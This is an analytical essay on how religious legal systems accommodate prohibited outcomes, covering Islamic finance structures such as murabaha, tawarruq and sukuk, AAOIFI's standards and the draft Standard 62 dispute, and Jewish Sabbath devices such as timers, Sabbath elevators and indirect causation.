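AAOIFI's Standard 8 allows a bank to appoint the customer as its agent only in cases of dire need. The bank should pay the dealer directly where possible, and obtain documents from the dealer to confirm the purchase. Some time must also pass between the customer's purchase as agent and the bank's resale to him, so that it is clear who bore the risk at each moment. The standard does not specify how much time.

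Bank staff sometimes sign the sale to the customer before the bank has bought the goods. Islamic Finance News' *Remaining parameters of Murabahah transaction* describes this as a common mistake, but gives no figures for how often it happens. When sharia auditors discovered such sales, the boards removed the income from the banks' profits and gave it to charity. This penalty gives banks a financial reason to buy the goods first, even when the customer's payments would be the same either way.

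### Selling goods to raise cash

Murabaha works for a customer who wants a car, but not for one who needs cash to pay wages or an old debt. Two older contracts can provide cash through sales. One is bay' al-'inah, the Islamic counterpart of the Talmud's sale and buyback. In El-Gamal's example, someone who needs money sells a stapler to a financier for 100 in cash and immediately buys it back for 105, payable in a year.

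Muslim jurists disagreed about this contract. The Hanbali and Maliki schools forbade it, the Hanbalis on the basis of sayings of Muhammad and the Malikis because it uses legal means to reach an illegal end. Abu Yusuf, of the Hanafi school, and al-Shafi'i, founder of the Shafi'i school, judged each sale separately and found both valid. They would not ban the arrangement on a guess about the parties' intentions, as long as the contract for one sale did not require the other.

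Critics of 'inah can cite some of the earliest Muslim authorities. *Debate on Tawarruq*, Ahmed and Aleshaikh's history of these rulings, quotes Muhammad's companion Ibn Abbas as warning, "do not sell dirham by dirham and involve silk in between". Dirhams are silver coins, and silk was a common commodity for such sales. AAOIFI also treats 'inah as forbidden. Its Standard 8 voids a murabaha if the customer sold the goods to the bank himself, or owns most of the company that did. If he is related to the seller, the bank must check that the sale is not a trick to carry out 'inah.

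Tawarruq brings in a third party. The person who needs money buys a commodity on credit from one trader and sells it for cash to another. In the classical form, he arranges the second sale himself, to a buyer with no connection to the original seller. He can sell the goods for whatever price he can get, or keep them.

Early jurists allowed this but wanted the original seller to stay out of the resale. A man sold goods to his sister on credit, and she asked him to resell them for her in the market. Saeed bin Musayyib, an eminent jurist who died around 713, told him he was not allowed to. In a similar case, a silk merchant's female customers asked him to resell what they had bought from him, since he knew the market. Hasan al-Basri advised him that he could tell them where the market was, but should hand over the silk and leave the selling to them.

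It is unclear whether most classical jurists approved of tawarruq. The explanatory notes to AAOIFI's separate standard on tawarruq, Standard 30, say that the majority allowed it and prohibited 'inah. The notes, reproduced in IslamicMarkets' *Monetization (Tawarruq)*, name only Ibn Taymiyyah and his pupil Ibn al-Qayyim as opponents of tawarruq. But El-Gamal says that most jurists considered it invalid, defective or reprehensible, and Al-Jarhi's *Organized Tawarruq* (2007) calls the claim of majority approval a common error.

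The old texts use the terms tawarruq and 'inah loosely. Ahmed and Aleshaikh found that some jurists discussed tawarruq under the heading of 'inah, so a modern reader has to work out which contract they meant. In El-Gamal's example of tawarruq, the stapler goes back to the dealer who first supplied it, which makes the contract look more like 'inah. A jurist could reasonably reject this version and accept one in which the stapler is sold to a stranger.

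### Organised tawarruq

Modern banks usually arrange the whole sequence for the customer, which jurists call organised tawarruq. The commodity is often a metal, which is standardised and easy to sell. Both Islamic banks and conventional banks with Islamic departments offer organised tawarruq, according to Al-Shalhoob's study of Saudi Arabia, *Organised Tawarruq in Islamic Law* (2007).

The table shows how the cash and the metal move when a customer wants about 20,000. The figures include an assumed cost to him of 100 in total for brokers' fees and the difference between buying and selling prices.

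| Step | Owner of the metal afterwards | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| The bank buys metal from broker A | The bank | The bank pays 20,000 |
| The bank sells the metal to the customer on credit | The customer | Nobody pays yet, but the customer owes 21,000 in a year |
| The bank, as the customer's agent, sells the metal to broker B | Broker B | The customer receives 19,900 |
| The debt falls due a year later | Broker B or a later buyer | The customer pays the bank 21,000 |

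The customer pays 1,100, or 5.5 percent, for the use of 19,900. An ordinary loan at 5 percent would have cost him 995. Kahf and Barakat, whom Ahmed and Aleshaikh cite, argue for this reason that organised tawarruq is worse than usury. They think it implausible that Islamic law would forbid a loan at interest and allow a costlier and riskier way to get the same money.

The customer never wanted the metal and would not have bought it if the bank had not promised to turn it into cash. El-Gamal describes a version in which the last buyer sells the goods back to the original supplier in a fourth sale.

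Organised tawarruq also carries less risk than the classical form. In classical tawarruq, the customer sells the goods in the market himself and may get a bad price or find no buyer, and this risk is what exempts the sale from the ban on interest. In organised tawarruq, the bank has usually arranged the buyer before the customer owns anything. The price could still move between the sales, but it will rarely move far if they are only minutes apart.

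### The academies and the banks

Two international academies of jurists have prohibited organised tawarruq. One of them, the Islamic Fiqh Academy of the Muslim World League, ruled on it in Mecca in December 2003. IslamOnline's *تمويل مال من البنك بطريق التورق المحرم* (on bank finance through forbidden tawarruq) gives the Arabic text. The ruling covers cases where the bank undertakes to resell the commodity for the customer, whether by contract or by custom.

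The academy held that this undertaking makes the transaction resemble 'inah, and that in many cases the parties do not take possession as the law requires. Its broadest objection was that the bank is really providing cash in return for a larger sum, through mostly fictitious sales.

At an earlier session, the same academy had allowed what it called real tawarruq. In that transaction, the buyer takes possession of the goods, bears the risk of their loss and tries to sell them himself for cash. The academy therefore did not object to someone buying goods only because he needs money. It objected when the bank took over the resale and left the customer with nothing to do as an owner.

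In November 2007, the League's academy prohibited reverse tawarruq, a version that banks use for deposits. The customer gives the bank cash and appoints it to buy a commodity for him. The bank then buys the commodity from him at a higher price, payable later. In this way, a deposit of 20,000 can become a debt of 20,600 without the bank paying interest. IslamQA's *Ruling on "reverse tawarruq" or "reverse muraabahah"* quotes the resolution. The academy found the product similar to 'inah because nobody wants the commodity and the bank has committed itself to buying it. It added that Islamic finance should support real economic activity.

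The OIC's International Islamic Fiqh Academy reached the same result in Sharjah in April 2009. Resolution 179, in *Essence and Types of Tawaruq (Fiqh Compliant vs Bank Structured)* (2009), permits a person to buy on credit and resell to someone other than the original seller. It prohibits the organised and reverse forms because the financier and the customer collude to obtain cash now for a larger debt later. The collusion may be "explicit, implicit or customary", so a bank can't avoid the ruling by leaving the resale out of the contract. The academy recommended that banks set up interest-free loan funds as an alternative for people who need cash.

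Some of the trade press misreported these rulings. *What are the consequences and significance of the UAE’s withdrawal*, in Islamic Finance News, said the OIC academy had banned only reverse tawarruq and concluded that most Gulf banks would not be directly affected. But the resolution expressly covers organised tawarruq too. *Strengthen the practice, rather than prohibiting it*, by a sharia scholar in the same journal, dates the League's ban on organised tawarruq to 2007. The League issued that ban in 2003, and its 2007 ruling dealt with deposits.

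AAOIFI takes a slightly more permissive position in Standard 30, which it adopted in November 2006, according to IslamicMarkets. The customer should sell the commodity himself or through an agent other than the bank, and the bank should not arrange an agent for him. But if regulations allow him to sell only through the bank, he may appoint the bank once he has received the commodity. The standard also says that tawarruq "is not a mode of investment or financing" and should serve only a particular need. AAOIFI imposed these limits partly to stop the use of tawarruq from expanding.

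Banks kept using organised tawarruq despite the OIC ruling. By August 2009, four months later, a large Islamic bank in Malaysia had launched a tawarruq product that used mobile phone airtime as the commodity. Zawya (2009) reported the launch, and also that a prominent Gulf sharia adviser had ruled organised tawarruq valid. Ahmed and Aleshaikh say that banks have used organised tawarruq extensively, particularly in some Gulf countries, both to lend and to take deposits. They conclude that this practice conflicts with both the modern and the historical rulings.

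Malaysia's central bank permits organised tawarruq, and banks there charge for late payment within limits it sets, according to Mahersaham's *Tawarruq in Islamic Finance*, a guide for retail investors. Customers there may therefore lack some of the protection that AAOIFI's Standard 8, on murabaha, gives a late payer. Pakistan's central bank lists Standard 8 among the AAOIFI standards it has adopted, but not Standard 30, on tawarruq.

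### The charge of legal arbitrage

El-Gamal, an economist at Rice University, argues that the industry mostly practises what he calls sharia arbitrage. In regulatory arbitrage, lawyers and bankers take a product that a country forbids and rebuild it in a form its rules allow. Sharia arbitrage does this for pious Muslims who refuse conventional loans. The bank starts with a conventional loan and turns it into a contract that jurists approve. In *Islamic Finance* (2006), El-Gamal calls this "rent-seeking" because, in his view, the people who design and certify these contracts earn fees from the prohibition without giving customers a better product.

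One technique is to describe the same transaction differently to different audiences. In 1999, the federal bank regulator allowed an American branch of the United Bank of Kuwait to offer murabaha home finance, reasoning that murabaha was "functionally equivalent to, or a logical outgrowth of secured real estate lending". Customers of such schemes may find the words "loan" and "interest" in their documents, and the provider's jurists assure them that regulators require this language. Customers can also deduct the markup from their taxes as mortgage interest.

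The regulator's decision concerned what American banks may do, so it does not settle how religious law classifies the transaction. The bank's own argument in an earlier application, which El-Gamal also cites, is harder to dismiss. The bank maintained that its Islamic lease had the same economic substance as secured lending. Defenders who say that a transaction's legal category is its substance have to explain why the bank could rely on economic substance when that helped it.

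El-Gamal also criticizes the practice of putting extra parties between the lender and the borrower. Each new sale makes it harder for a jurist to call the whole transaction a loan, but also adds legal fees and taxes. Banks therefore add as few steps as their jurists will accept. He thinks one extra step is often enough. In tawarruq, that step is the sale to a third party.

Prices give some support to his view that the products are loans under another name. In 2003 HSBC told customers in the United Arab Emirates that it set the rates on its Islamic car finance to compete with conventional car loans. It also said it would initially fund the cars with money from conventional sources. El-Gamal quotes a journalist in *Fortune* who found one bank's murabaha markup very close to the prevailing interest rate. These reports cover single banks, so they do not show how closely Islamic rates follow conventional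 ones across the industry.

HSBC's sharia committee answered that a seller may charge any profit the buyer agrees to, and that there is no reason for a car to cost more or less because the finance is Islamic. A genuine trader who sells on credit must also compete with banks, so this is a fair reply to anyone who treats equal prices as proof of riba, but it does not show that the bank is a genuine trader.

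El-Gamal rejects the comparison some practitioners make between murabaha and marriage, where the same conduct is a virtue with a contract and a grave sin without one. Islamic law forbids sexual relations unless a marriage contract permits them, but it permits financial dealings unless they contain something forbidden, such as riba. A marriage contract can therefore make sexual relations permissible, but a sale contract does not settle whether the transaction contains riba.

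Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a jurist whom Islamic banks often consult, defends murabaha by pointing to the bank's liability. A customer who buys goods as the bank's agent holds them on trust, so the bank bears the risk until it sells them to him. El-Gamal replies that modern secured lending has made this distinction obsolete, because a lender already has a claim on the property. His reply is only partly convincing, because a borrower whose mortgaged car burns still owes the debt, while a murabaha bank whose car burns before the resale has no debtor. After the resale, the murabaha bank is in much the same position as a conventional lender. Both can have a mortgage on the car and collect 21,000 whatever happens to it.

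Defenders can also point to the fixed debt and the limits on penalties. Both last until the customer has paid, and they are worth much more than the ownership risk. In the example, a six-month delay costs the bank 525 that it could have charged on a loan, while a day's ownership costs it an expected 0.11. The limits also address the oldest known form of riba. Ahmed and Aleshaikh describe how, before Islam, a debtor who could not pay got more time in return for a larger debt. Under Standard 8, a customer in difficulty never owes the bank more than the price he agreed to.

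But these protections alone cannot turn a loan into a sale. If a lender lent 100, to be repaid as 105, and promised never to charge for delay, the extra 5 would still be riba. Defenders must therefore also rely on the bank's period of ownership, even though it is worth very little in money.

Organised tawarruq could undermine the limit on debt as well. A customer who cannot pay the 21,000 he owes could raise the money through a new tawarruq at the same markup and owe 22,050 a year later, before dealing costs. Each sale would have a fixed price, but together the sales would give him more time in return for a larger debt. Standard 8 forbids a bank to refinance a customer by selling him the same commodity in a second murabaha.

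## Sukuk: how a bond is written as ownership of an asset

Islamic law generally forbids selling a debt, so a bank can't easily sell what its murabaha customers owe it. Governments and large companies borrow from many investors at once and need to offer them something they can resell, so they use sukuk, certificates that give each investor a share in an asset or venture. Accounting Today's *Islamic finance body delays rule shift after investor warnings* puts the sukuk market at $1 trillion. Moody's expects issuers to sell about $280 billion of sukuk in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Sharjah Islamic Bank raises $500m through 5-year sukuk* (2026).

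### Selling a building and leasing it back

Suppose a company needs 100 million for five years and owns an office building worth that much. It sets up a special-purpose entity, a separate company that exists only for this transaction. The entity sells certificates to investors for 100 million, buys the building with the money and declares that it holds the building in trust for the investors. It then leases the building back to the company for 5 million a year and passes the rent to the certificate holders.

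The company also signs a purchase undertaking, a promise to buy the building back for 100 million after five years, or earlier if it defaults. The entity uses this money to redeem the certificates. The company stays in the building throughout. It receives 100 million, pays 5 million a year and returns 100 million at the end, as it would on a bond at 5 percent.

The buyback price determines whether the holders bear an owner's risk. The table compares a sukuk with a fixed buyback price to one in which the holders really own the building and receive whatever it is worth. It leaves out the rent. The last row assumes the company is bankrupt and its unsecured creditors recover 30 percent of what it owes them.

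| After five years | Holders receive under the usual structure | Holders receive with real transfer of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Building worth 100 million, company solvent | 100 million | 100 million |
| Building worth 60 million, company solvent | 100 million | 60 million |
| Building worth 130 million, company solvent | 100 million | 130 million |
| Building worth 60 million, company bankrupt | 30 million | 60 million |

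If the asset's value falls to 60 million and the company stays solvent, holders of the usual sukuk collect 125 million, including five years' rent. Real owners would collect 85 million, less than they invested.

In a murabaha, the bank bears the risk for a day that the goods will be destroyed. Holders of the usual sukuk may avoid even that risk. Mohamed Damak, who heads Islamic finance at the rating agency S&P, told the financial news service IFR, in an article that Zawya republished, that the company behind a sukuk currently covers risks such as the destruction or nationalisation of the asset. Almost the only way the holders can then lose money is if the company fails, which is also the main risk of a bond.

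### Asset-based and asset-backed sukuk

A sukuk is asset-based if the company keeps legal title to the building. The holders have only a beneficial interest, which is a claim to the building's benefits. If the company defaults, they have a claim only against the company. A sukuk is asset-backed if legal title passes to the entity on the holders' behalf. If the company defaults, the holders can take and sell the building, but they have no claim on the company's other property. Most international sukuk are asset-based.

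Lawyers distinguish a true sale from a loan secured on the same asset. *Purchase Undertakings in Recent Sukuk Issuances* (Coats and Motani, 2010) lists three questions that English law treats as relevant: whether the buyer can claim against the seller if the asset turns out to be worth less than he paid, whether he must give the seller any profit he makes on it, and whether the seller can get the asset back by returning the money. In the usual building sukuk, all three answers suggest a loan, because the company buys the building back at a fixed price equal to the sum it originally received, which protects the holders from a fall in value and gives the company any rise.

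Still, a purchase undertaking is weaker than the guarantee behind an ordinary bond. If the company refuses to pay, a bondholder with an English-law guarantee can sue for the whole debt. With a purchase undertaking, the entity would have to ask an English court to order the company to complete the purchase. If the court declined, the entity could claim only the difference between the promised price and the market value, which is 40 million in the example. The holders would have to recover the other 60 million from the building, which could be difficult if the company had kept the title.

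Coats and Motani, partners at the law firm Clifford Chance, compare sukuk from 2006 and 2007 that exposed investors to very different amounts of risk. Jebel Ali Free Zone, in Dubai, sold 7.5 billion dirhams of sukuk based on a partnership. It promised to buy out the investors' share on maturity or default, and the events that counted as default were much like those in a conventional bond. Tamweel, a home-finance company in the United Arab Emirates, sold a portfolio of properties and leases outright to back a $210 million issue. Tamweel had to buy a property back only if it had misdescribed the property at the time of the sale, or if the customer living there objected to the transfer. If customers later stopped paying, the investors bore the loss.

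The Saudi Electricity Company took a middle course when it sold 5 billion riyals of sukuk backed by its right to charge customers for reading meters and sending bills. If customers didn't pay, the holders bore the shortfall unless the company had caused it by default or negligence. After five years, however, they could make the company buy back their certificates at 90 percent of face value. They were also due an extra payment of up to 10 percent if income from the meters was sufficient. An investor who sold then would normally recover all his capital, but a tenth of it depended on that income.

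### Usmani's criticism and the 2008 statement

Muhammad Taqi Usmani had defended murabaha by arguing that the bank bears the risk until it sells the goods. He applied the same principle to sukuk in IslamiCity's *Sukuk and their Contemporary Applications*, a paper he wrote as chairman of AAOIFI's sharia council, and found that most sukuk did not meet it.

Usmani objected first to the way issuers limited the investors' profit. Most sukuk paid a percentage based on LIBOR, and the manager of the venture kept anything above it as an "incentive" for good management. In his example, a venture should earn 15 percent when the market interest rate is 5 percent. If bad management reduces the return to 10 percent, the manager still keeps everything above 5 percent as a reward.

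He also objected to managers who promised to lend the holders money whenever profits fell short of the expected payment. The manager had usually sold them the assets, and Muhammad prohibited combining a sale with a loan.

Usmani's most serious objection was to the promise to buy back the assets at face value. He wrote that virtually all sukuk guaranteed the investors' principal in this way, although no jurist had ever allowed a partner or investment manager to guarantee it. *Balancing Shariah Authenticity and Market Stability* (2025), a study of AAOIFI's later reform, attributes to him an estimate that 85 percent of sukuk did not comply with Islamic law, but his paper contains no such figure.

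Usmani conceded that when Islamic banks were few and weak, sharia boards had approved transactions that "more closely resemble stratagems than actual transactions". The boards had expected the banks to move on to real profit-sharing, but he thought the banks were instead competing to copy conventional products.

In February 2008, AAOIFI's sharia board issued a statement requiring that tradable sukuk give their holders real ownership and that the manager remove the assets from his own books. A manager could no longer promise to lend money to cover shortfalls, but he could build up a reserve for them. Most importantly, the board prohibited a manager, partner or agent from promising to buy the assets back at face value, but allowed a promise to buy them at market value or at a price agreed at the time of purchase.

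The statement made an exception for leases, under which a lessee may promise to buy the leased asset at face value if he is not also the investors' partner, manager or agent. This is apparently because a manager who guarantees the capital he manages turns the investment into a loan, whereas a lessee is only a customer agreeing to buy something. But the company in the example is a lessee, so it may promise to pay 100 million for a building worth 60 million, and the holders are as safe as they were before.

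Issuers used the exception. According to *Balancing Shariah Authenticity and Market Stability*, the market largely shifted to lease-based sukuk, and many of these kept the buyback at face value. Lease-based sukuk were already the most common kind when AAOIFI issued its statement, as Arab News' *AAOIFI Proposals Spark Fresh Sukuk Debate* reported, so the exception also protected much of the existing market. Regulators have written the exception into their own rules. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Characteristics of True Sale and Repurchase of Assets* repeats it, and the State Bank of Pakistan exempts lease-based sukuk from the ban on buying back at face value.

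Sales of new sukuk fell by half between January and September 2008. MEED's *The evolution of Islamic bonds* (2008) attributes the fall to both AAOIFI's ruling and the global credit crunch, whose effects are hard to separate.

Some jurists also doubt whether the lease is valid. A company that sells a building, leases it back and promises to repurchase it has done something close to 'inah, the forbidden sale and buyback. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, the OIC's body of jurists, had taken this view in an earlier resolution but later reopened the matter. Its *Regarding the Suggestions of the Committee established by the Secretariat* called for a symposium on whether leasing an asset to its seller is 'inah and whether issuers may redeem such sukuk at face value.

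### Draft Standard 62

In November 2023, AAOIFI published a draft of Standard 62, a new sukuk standard that would require real ownership in lease-based sukuk too. According to *United Arab Emirates*, a commentary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the draft requires holders to share in the liability for the assets as well as the reward, so a right to rental income alone is not enough. The company may not sell the certificate holders an asset if it can't transfer ownership of it. In the example, the company would have to transfer the building itself, and the holders would bear the fall to 60 million.

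AAOIFI cannot force anyone to adopt its standards, but they are mandatory in the United Arab Emirates, whose Islamic banks are among the largest buyers of sukuk. Banks there may not arrange or trade sukuk that break the standards, and may buy such sukuk only to hold until maturity.

Investors objected because they had bought sukuk for the company's promise to pay, not the building. Damak told GlobalCapital's *Sukuk to securitization?* (2024) that current investors "don't want the assets" and instead want the risk of an ordinary unsecured creditor. An Islamic investor who is barred from buying bonds can get nearly the same risk and return from a sukuk, while a conventional fund can treat the sukuk as one more bond. Investors also price sukuk much as they price bonds. When Sharjah Islamic Bank sold $500 million of five-year sukuk in September 2026, investors accepted a yield 1.05 percentage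 points above that of five-year US government bonds.

Companies benefit from selling to both groups. GlobalCapital reports that a financially strong Middle Eastern issuer can save 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points a year by selling sukuk instead of conventional bonds. On $500 million, that is $500,000 to $750,000 a year. Investors who had to bear losses on property would probably demand a higher return, which could wipe out the saving.

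Rating agencies object to a central part of the proposal. Fitch Ratings rates most sukuk by the creditworthiness of the company that promises to buy back the assets. It says it could not rate sukuk whose buyback price depended on the market and could reduce what holders receive. Yet since 2008, the market price has been one of the few buyback prices that AAOIFI lets a manager, partner or agent promise, so the same feature makes these sukuk acceptable to AAOIFI and unratable for Fitch. Usmani had anticipated this conflict. He argued that conventional agencies recognise quality only where someone guarantees the capital, and that Islamic banks should support an Islamic rating agency instead.

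Other objections are practical. A government may be unable to transfer an airport or port to investors, some of them foreign, and a bank that sells its best assets weakens its balance sheet. Naoufal (2026) adds that under international accounting rules, banks holding genuinely asset-backed sukuk would probably have to record them at fair value, which would make their reported earnings less stable.

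AAOIFI's secretary general, Omar Mustafa Ansari, answered the objections in an interview with Bloomberg News that Accounting Today republished. "Anybody who wants a pure bond should go to the conventional market," he said. He also argued that investors should consider what happens in a default, when owners could take over or sell the assets quickly instead of waiting with other creditors. The last row of the table illustrates his point, with 60 million for owners and 30 million for creditors. But that result depends on a court letting the holders take the building, and Bashar Al Natoor of Fitch told Naoufal that such cases remain largely untested in the main sukuk-issuing countries.

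### Postponements and a possible compromise

AAOIFI extended the deadline for comments twice, the second time to 31 July 2024. At public hearings in February 2025, it said it would probably approve the standard that year and give issuers one to three years to comply, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Sukuk Brief* (2025). By 28 April it was amending the draft in response to the industry's comments, according to its *Press Release from the Accounting and Auditing Organisation for Islamic Financial Institutions* (2025). Ansari told Bloomberg, "We have put it on hold." He promised at least one more round of talks and said the final standard would not apply to existing sukuk. In June 2026, AAOIFI still described the standard as a draft.

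Accounting Today reports that the two sides are looking for a structure that pays like debt in normal times and gives holders an owner's rights on default. In the example, holders would presumably receive 100 million from a solvent company even if the building were worth 60 million, and would take the building if the company failed. This would protect them better in a bankruptcy than most sukuk do now. Usmani's main objection would remain, because a solvent company would still guarantee their capital.

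Some issuers have experimented before the text is final. Simpson and Ahlesaadat (2026), in *The Future Of Islamic Finance*, report that Saudi Arabia structured a sovereign sukuk in line with the draft in September 2025 and attracted far more orders than it needed. They take this as evidence of demand for sukuk that behave more like shares, but they do not say how much of the assets' risk the buyers accepted. Issuers in the United Arab Emirates began to include clauses on transferring and registering assets but have since scaled them back.

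## Sabbath devices: how an act is moved from the person to the machine

The Sabbath laws forbid acts, so a Jew who wants a lamp to come on during the Sabbath needs it to light without his counting as the person who lit it under religious law. Renaming a contract doesn't achieve this. He can set a machine before the Sabbath begins, use one that runs all day regardless of what he does, vary a current that already flows, cause the result only indirectly, or act through a mechanism that adds delay and chance. In general, the more control a device gives him on the Sabbath itself, the more rabbis object to it.

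### Machines set beforehand

On Friday afternoon a householder sets a timer to turn his lamp off at 11 p.m. and on again at 7 a.m. The timer closes the circuit on Saturday morning while he is asleep. According to *The Use of Elevators on Shabbat*, a chapter by the American rabbi Chaim Jachter on Sefaria, the *Shulchan Arukh* follows the early rabbinic school of Hillel, which let people arrange before the Sabbath for their tools to work during it. The householder acted only on a weekday, and the commandment to rest does not mention tools.

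According to The Forward's *Does Switch Really Make It Kosher To Switch Lights on Shabbat?*, observant Jews have used timers for decades to control lights, air conditioners and hot plates. A timer is closer to a loophole than to a legal fiction, because nobody has to describe anything falsely to use one. But if the timer turns the lights off at 11, a user who wants to keep reading has to sit in the dark. In 2004 the Canadian rabbi Shmuel Veffer solved this problem with a lamp that stays on throughout the Sabbath, inside a cylinder that the reader twists to hide the bulb.

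Someone who resets a timer on the Sabbath acts on the day itself. *Shemirat Shabbat Kehilchatah*, a widely used modern guide, permits adjusting certain timers to turn a light on sooner, but only in great need, according to Jachter's chapter on ovens on Sefaria.

### The elevator that stops at every floor

A Sabbath elevator runs on a fixed program and stops at every floor for 20 to 30 seconds, so nobody has to press a button. A resident who rides from the ground to the tenth floor waits through nine stops, which take nearly four minutes at 25 seconds each.

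If the program alone moves the elevator, riding in it is like sitting under a lamp on a timer. Yosef Eliyahu Henkin, an American authority, and Yehudah Unterman, a chief rabbi of Israel, permitted it on this basis. Unterman recalled great scholars riding with a non-Jew who had pressed the button, and said they never worried about their own weight. Yitzchak Weisz was concerned about weight, because a heavier cab makes the motor draw more current. Yaakov Breisch objected to riding at all. The rabbis of the Talmud had forbidden being carried in a sedan chair on the Sabbath, and he saw no difference between travelling horizontally and vertically. Almost no other authority accepted his comparison.

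Levi Yitzchak Halperin, who headed the Institute for Science and Halacha in Jerusalem, spent sixteen years studying elevator use on the Sabbath and consulted the leading manufacturers. Earlier rabbis had thought the ride up was the main problem. Halperin permitted riding up but forbade riding down unless engineers modified the elevator.

His reason depends on the counterweight, which in most elevators balances a half-full cab, as Ohr Somayach's *Shabbat Elevators* explains. Suppose the cab can hold 1,000 kilograms of passengers. If it goes down with 300 kilograms aboard, the counterweight is 200 kilograms heavier than the loaded cab, and the motor has to overcome the difference. An 80-kilogram man who steps in cuts the difference to 120 kilograms, so his weight does part of the motor's work. If the passengers weigh 700 kilograms, the loaded cab is heavier than the counterweight, and the motor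 has to hold it back. The motor can then act as a generator and feed electricity into the power lines. An engineer who advised Halperin told Jachter that lights in the World Trade Center used to burn brighter at about five o'clock, when full elevators were going down.

Halperin concluded that a passenger who helps cause an elevator's descent is also responsible for the lamps, brakes and door motors that the descent activates. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach answered that the elevator would make the same trip without the passenger. He compared the passenger to someone who writes over existing letters in the same ink, which does not count as writing because it achieves nothing new. Halperin cited a Talmudic case in which a person breaks the Sabbath by putting out one candle and lighting another at the same moment, even though the room is no brighter than before.

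Auerbach also called the passenger a mere helper. When one party can do a job alone and another cannot, Jewish law disregards the weaker party's help, and the motor can lower the cab by itself. Halperin replied that the motor draws less current when passengers help it, and at that reduced current it could not lower the cab alone. Auerbach was comparing the trip with the same trip without the passenger, while Halperin looked at the forces that actually moved the cab.

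In September 2009 four leading ultra-Orthodox rabbis, Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, Shmuel Wosner, Nissim Karelitz and Chaim Kanievsky, forbade the use of Sabbath elevators. Nahshoni, in *Rabbi Elyashiv*, reports that they relied on a professional opinion and spoke of "actual desecration of the Sabbath". Eight years earlier, according to Religion News Service, the Israeli parliament had required buildings with more than one elevator to set one aside for Sabbath use. In The Jerusalem Post's *Leading rabbis issue halachic ruling against Shabbat elevators*, a source close to Kanievsky says that he signed after hearing that the other three had. Elyashiv had permitted these elevators until shortly before the ruling, according to a summary, quoted by Ynet, of a later rabbinic meeting.

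Halperin, whose research had done the most to raise doubts about the elevators, said he would keep certifying the ones his institute had examined. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *On uncertain ground after elevator ruling* (2009), the ultra-Orthodox commentator Jonathan Rosenblum predicted that no young couple would move to a ninth or tenth floor "if it becomes a prison for them".

Rabbis still disagree about Sabbath elevators. Peninei Halakha's *Elevators*, part of a popular Israeli code, treats the lenient view as the main one but commends people who are strict. Star-K's *Going Up* (2024), from an American kosher certification agency, reports a ruling by its rabbinical administrator, Moshe Heinemann, that healthy people should avoid Sabbath elevators but the elderly or infirm may use them. Newer elevators raise further problems because they have infrared door sensors and constantly weigh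 the cab, so a passenger changes a reading just by walking in. Star-K, which also certifies a company that makes the modifications, wants technicians to disable these sensors while the doors are open.

David Yosef, Israel's Sephardi chief rabbi, has since told a deputy mayor of Jerusalem that the city should not block ultra-Orthodox high-rises over this dispute. He wrote that most authorities permit an elevator that meets all the conditions, according to the property site Buy It In Israel. Some rabbis at first supported a newer system, Ma'alin Bakodesh, but after others objected, they permitted it only for people with medical needs, the site says.

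### A current that already flows

A designer can also leave the circuit closed throughout the Sabbath and let the user make the current stronger or weaker. Nobody then closes a circuit, an act that counts as building under Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz's theory. If no part glows, there is no kindling either. In The Jewish Link's *How Kosher Is the Kosher Switch?*, the American rabbi Gil Student writes that the Zomet Institute, an Israeli organisation that adapts machines to Jewish law, bases its solutions on modulating currents. He calls the approach interesting but controversial.

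A person who wears a hearing aid, for example, switches it on before the Sabbath, and whenever somebody speaks to him, the voice increases the current in the device. Auerbach noted that people commonly talk to hearing aid wearers on the Sabbath anyway. Jachter says that most authorities allow people to increase a current when there is considerable need.

A dispute over synagogue microphones tested the limits of this reasoning. Unterman had asked William Low, a physicist at the Hebrew University, to design a loudspeaker system for the Sabbath. Sefaria's *Electric Substitutes for Chanukkah and Sabbath Lights* lists its features. The system used transistors instead of tubes, so nothing heated up, and ran on batteries charged beforehand. It stayed on for the whole Sabbath inside a locked case, so nobody could adjust the volume. The speaker's voice only manipulated energy already stored in the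 microphone and created none.

Unterman approved the design for South African synagogues in December 1969, but not for Israeli ones, because he feared that builders there would not follow the plans exactly. In 1970 Moshe Feinstein signed a ban on behalf of an association of American rabbis. By 1971 Unterman was explaining that he had meant his permission only for communities where ordinary microphones were so well established that people had forgotten that using them broke the Sabbath. He said that a synagogue that had never used one should not install the improved system. He seems to have approved the system only as a way to reduce an existing violation.

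### Indirect causation

Exodus says not to "do" any work on the Sabbath. The rabbis of the Talmud inferred that a person may cause work that he doesn't do himself, and they called such indirect causation grama. Their standard case is a spreading fire. A person may not pour water on it unless life is in danger, but he may place jars of water in its path. When the fire reaches the jars, the heat bursts them and the water puts the fire out.

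Yet winnowing is one of the thirty-nine forbidden classes of labour, and the person who winnows only throws grain into the air, where the wind separates the chaff. Medieval authorities therefore disagreed about whether indirect acts were permitted or forbidden when no source settled the matter. Moses Isserles, known as the Rema, whose sixteenth-century glosses made the *Shulchan Arukh* usable for Ashkenazi Jews, ruled as a compromise that a Jew may deliberately use grama on the Sabbath only to avoid a great loss. Later authorities broadened this to great need.

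Jachter thinks the limit exists because people could otherwise do every kind of work on the Sabbath indirectly. He cites Nahmanides, the thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, who explained several other rabbinic bans in the same way. The rabbis wanted to prevent people from keeping every technical rule and still not having a meaningful Sabbath.

Modern engineers rely heavily on a Talmudic murder case in which a man ties someone up in the desert at night and the victim dies of heat the next day. The killing is indirect because the sun was not up when the man tied the knots. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz applied this reasoning to dairy farms. A farmer may attach a milking machine's tubes to the cow while the power is off, and a timer starts the machine later. Karelitz allowed this because unmilked cows suffer and farmers would lose a great deal of money.

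Zomet's telephone works on the same principle. On an ordinary phone, the user completes a circuit by lifting the receiver. Zomet's phone, by contrast, sends out a pulse about every ten seconds to detect whether the receiver is up, and if it is, the phone completes the circuit itself. The pulse is absent when the user lifts the receiver, just as the sun was absent at night. The Israeli army has bought hundreds of these phones for essential matters that are not emergencies. Jachter implies that soldiers used ordinary phones before, so here the device has increased Sabbath observance.

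Joseph B. Soloveitchik, a leading American authority, rejected the comparison with the sun because the electricity is already running when the user lifts the receiver. Jachter replies that the timer corresponds to the sun, and the electricity to the natural forces that move the sun, which were also at work during the night. A second objection comes from a medieval ruling that a system people routinely use cannot count as indirect. Defenders answer that the delayed version is still unusual because people usually ride wheelchairs and milk cows without the delay, an answer that makes the permission depend on the devices remaining rare.

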